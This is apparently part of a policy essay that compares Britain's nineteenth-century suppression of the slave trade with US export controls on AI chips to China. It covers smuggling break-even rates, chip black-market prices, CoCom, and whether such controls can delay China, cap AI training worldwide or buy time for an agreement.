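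The slave trade to Brazil ended when Brazil itself enforced a ban. Beijing has likewise limited imports of American chips, and James links the rise in black-market prices partly to a freeze by Chinese customs. But Brazil's government was prepared to leave planters short of workers, while Beijing wants Chinese companies to have more compute from Chinese suppliers. Huawei and other domestic chipmakers used the dispute over H200 imports to go after Nvidia's 55 percent share of the market, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

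Another difference is that Britain banned its own slave trade before it tried to stop everyone else's, although it went on buying slave-grown sugar. The ban was a large concession, since British ships had carried about half of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. The United States has made no similar concession, and American companies still buy as many advanced chips as they can get. Beijing can therefore see the controls as an attempt to keep China behind, and it has no reason to treat them as a rule that might bind both sides.

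British governments of both parties kept up the campaign for sixty years, partly because they needed Dissenters' votes. Chip controls have had less steady support. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the US government tightened its rules, loosened them three times and tightened them again. Because the rules keep changing, Chinese companies can wait for the next president or trade deal to reopen the market, and smugglers can stockpile chips before the rules tighten again.

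### What smugglers can afford to lose

The risk-premium model transfers to chips with little change. Suppose a smuggler buys three servers abroad for $300,000 each and sells them in China at a 50 percent markup. If customs officers seize one, the other two bring in $900,000, which is what all three cost. With no other costs, the smuggler breaks even when losing one third of shipments. For a markup m, as a fraction of the foreign price, the break-even loss rate is m/(1 + m).

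This markup was realistic in 2025, when DIGITIMES reported that servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips sold in China for about $420,000 to $490,000, 50 percent above the standard price. The table varies the markup and then adds costs that the simple calculation omits.

| Markup in China | Break-even loss rate, no other costs | With other costs of 20% of the foreign price | With a penalty equal to the foreign price of lost chips |
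|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 8% | 13% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 175% | 64% | 56% | 47% |
| 400% | 80% | 76% | 67% |
| 500% | 83% | 80% | 71% |

All the figures are for a smuggler who pays the ordinary foreign price, loses everything on a seized shipment and does not mind risk. In the third column the smuggler also pays brokers, shippers and officials on every shipment, including those that fail. In the last column the smuggler has none of those costs but pays a fine for each loss. A smuggler who fears prison would stop at rates well below any of these.

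The 30 percent row corresponds to what Buxton said was an axiom at the Customs House, that nobody could suppress an illicit trade with a profit above 30 percent. At that markup a trader can lose 23 percent of shipments and still break even, which is close to the share of slave ships that cruisers stopped after 1807. The match is partly luck, but it helps explain why a navy that caught nearly a quarter of the ships did not end the trade.

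Markups on the newest chips rose far above 50 percent in 2026. According to OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, a server with eight B300 chips doubled in price within six months to 8 million yuan, or $1.1 million, compared with about $400,000 in the United States. This raised the markup from about 38 to 175 percent and the break-even loss rate from 27 to 64 percent. In *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, Ferreira (2026) reports that by late November sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of $570,000 to $680,000, so either American prices had also risen or the servers differed.

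If buyers really pay five times the foreign price, smugglers could lose about four shipments in five and still break even, so officials would have to seize about that many to make smuggling unprofitable by seizures alone. It would be a mistake to infer from these prices that smugglers actually lose that many, because brokers' profits and scarcity also raise the price of chips, and an asking price may be higher than anyone pays. Henry Labouchere made a similar mistake in 1850, when he credited the navy with the whole gap between what a captive should have cost in Cuba and the actual price.

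Comparing prices inside and outside China gives better evidence of what the controls do. After the November rule, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres renting to Chinese companies. Asian data centres looked for American customers and their rental prices dipped, Stan reports. Meanwhile, asking prices in China were extremely high. If growing Chinese demand were the only cause of those high prices, prices outside China should have risen too. The pattern resembles the widening gap between slave prices in Africa and the Americas, and suggests the controls are keeping some compute out of Chinese hands.

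The same gap gives the owners of those unsold servers a strong reason to send them to China. The rule could therefore reduce Chinese companies' total compute while increasing smuggling. Two weeks of price data is too little to estimate the size of either effect.

### Delay, a worldwide cap and time for an agreement

How much leakage matters, and so how much enforcement is needed, depends on what the controls are for. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the American aims as slowing China's AI progress and giving the United States more time to advance its own. Others want to use control over chips to limit the training of dangerous AI in every country, or to gain time to negotiate such limits.

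**Delaying a rival.** Controls that a rival partly evades can still delay it, but small reductions in compute cause little delay. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year and its AI capability depends only on compute. Controls that remove a share s of that compute set the country back by log₂(1/(1 − s)) years. Removing half sets it back one year, and removing 90 percent sets it back a little over three. Removing 11 percent, the share by which Eltis thought British pressure reduced the slave trade, sets it back only two months. The real delay would be shorter if the country copied ideas from abroad, and longer if the controls also slowed the growth of its compute.

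CoCom provides some evidence about how long export controls can delay a rival. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two figures for the 1970s are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things, and both came from officials with an interest in strict controls.

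ChinaTalk concludes that CoCom "worked" for practical purposes, despite constant complaints about enforcement. *Hard Then, Harder Now* is more doubtful, arguing that controls probably slowed the Soviet Union but that its main problem was a planned economy that could not make good use of the technology it obtained. If so, the same amount of leakage would help China much more, because its companies are good at absorbing and improving foreign technology. The Soviet case therefore supports the claim that leaky controls can cause delay, but the delay would probably be shorter for China.

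**Capping AI training everywhere.** A worldwide cap needs much tighter control, because it is meant to stop anyone from building a system above some level of danger, and one large training run could defeat it. The compute that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China was a small share of the world's total, but about as much as one leading American AI company had. Suppressing the slave trade, by contrast, had direct value even when it only partly succeeded, because each person whom the patrols spared the crossing was one fewer victim.

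*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a similar distinction. Supporters of export controls say the controls deny rivals an AI "ecosystem", meaning the economic benefits of using AI widely, which takes a great deal of compute. The paper accepts this reasoning, but argues that if the most advanced AI is a weapon that a rival wants to build, controls are unlikely to stop the rival from building it.

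A cap would also have to bind the United States, which the current controls do not attempt to do. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that dependence on a specific chip supply chain gives governments significant leverage over AI development, and that political will could grow quickly as AI changes the world, but it also warns that some international restraints could make the world less safe. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* argues that heavy controls on chips could help someone seize power permanently. The slave-trade evidence cannot settle that dispute, but it suggests that enforcers who find gaps will ask for wider powers, as Britain did in 1835, 1839 and 1845.

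**Winning time for an agreement.** Britain's coercion was most useful when it led another government to accept and enforce a rule. Britain's 1839 Act against Portuguese slavers was in force for only three years before Portugal signed a comprehensive treaty. Chip controls could in principle play the same role if Washington offered to relax them in return for limits that both the United States and China observed. China's strength makes it hard to force into an agreement, but would also help it enforce one on its own companies, which Brazil could not do in 1831.

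Using controls in this way conflicts with using them to delay China, because the United States would have to ease some of the restriction to get the agreement. It has already eased part of the restriction in exchange for minerals. The offer to ease controls also loses value as Chinese chips improve, so American negotiators cannot wait indefinitely. Britain could spend decades collecting treaties because its navy stayed strong and planters kept needing captives from Africa.

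### The campaign as a model

Writers on AI governance have made little use of the British campaign, and usually compare chip controls with CoCom or nuclear arms control instead. Writers on foreign policy cite the campaign more often. Defense.info's *When a Navy Draws Moral Lines at Sea* (2026) compares the West Africa Squadron with the fighting over a closed strait in March 2026 and concludes that "paper rules require steel hulls". Brazil's unenforced ban of 1831 fits that conclusion. But forty years of patrols by the squadron did not end the trade, and after 1850 Brazilian police and magistrates did most of the enforcement.

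Macmillan wrote *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* to oppose using the campaign this way. He criticises the Labour peer Clive Soley, who defended wars against dictators by pointing to Britain's persistence against slavers, and the historian Niall Ferguson, who wrote that Britain "simply sent a gunboat" to make Brazil comply. Macmillan calls it a myth that the campaign can serve as a model for today, and also a myth that Britain ended the trade by its own efforts. He calls the success of naval force a "half-myth", because force mattered in 1850 but had failed for long periods before that.

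He argues that intervention works by coercing the target government into cooperating. The intervening country must keep political support at home for long enough, and the target's government must be able to comply and willing to do so under pressure. These conditions were all met in 1850, after decades in which they had not coincided. He concludes that governments should use military force "sparingly, if at all".

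That advice concerns war, and refusing to sell chips does not put soldiers or civilians under fire. But his criticism of the history also applies to chips. People who cite the Royal Navy to show that one determined country can stop a trade leave out what the Brazilian state did. The harbour raids are missing when critics use the navy's low capture rate to argue that enforcement is useless. Both arguments ignore how the target government responded, which in the case of chips is the Chinese government.

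### One case, and a trade in people

A single campaign cannot show how often one-country enforcement succeeds. Macmillan calls this one an "extreme" case because it was so expensive, but most of the cost he cites was lost business, not spending on the campaign. The campaign was still unusual for its length and for how completely Britain dominated the sea.

Britain faced Portugal, Spain, Brazil, France and the United States with much the same navy, but its results varied with each country's strength and its government's interests. Captures rose when Spain accepted the equipment clause, and slavers then changed flags. These cases influenced one another, so they are not five independent tests. But CoCom, which covered a very different trade, had similar problems with intermediaries, divided allies and weakening enforcement. The evidence is therefore good enough to identify ways chip controls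 might fail, but not to predict how likely they are to fail.

The moral objection is more serious. The slave trade was wrong whatever anyone later did with the captives, so the case for British coercion rested on a wrong already being done to every person aboard the ships. Chips have many ordinary uses, and a government that restricts them has to show that the harm it prevents justifies the burden on hospitals, researchers and businesses. That argument depends on predictions about how China would use AI, or about what AI itself might do, so the moral authority of Britain's campaign does not carry over to chip controls.

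The difference also affects what counts as success. Officials can store or destroy a seized chip, but people taken off a slave ship needed food, medical care and real freedom, which many never received. Revolts by enslaved people also made Brazilian leaders more afraid of a conflict with Britain, and the chip trade has no equivalent. Smugglers in both trades, however, compare the price at the destination with the chance of getting caught, and look for a jurisdiction where the enforcer has no power.
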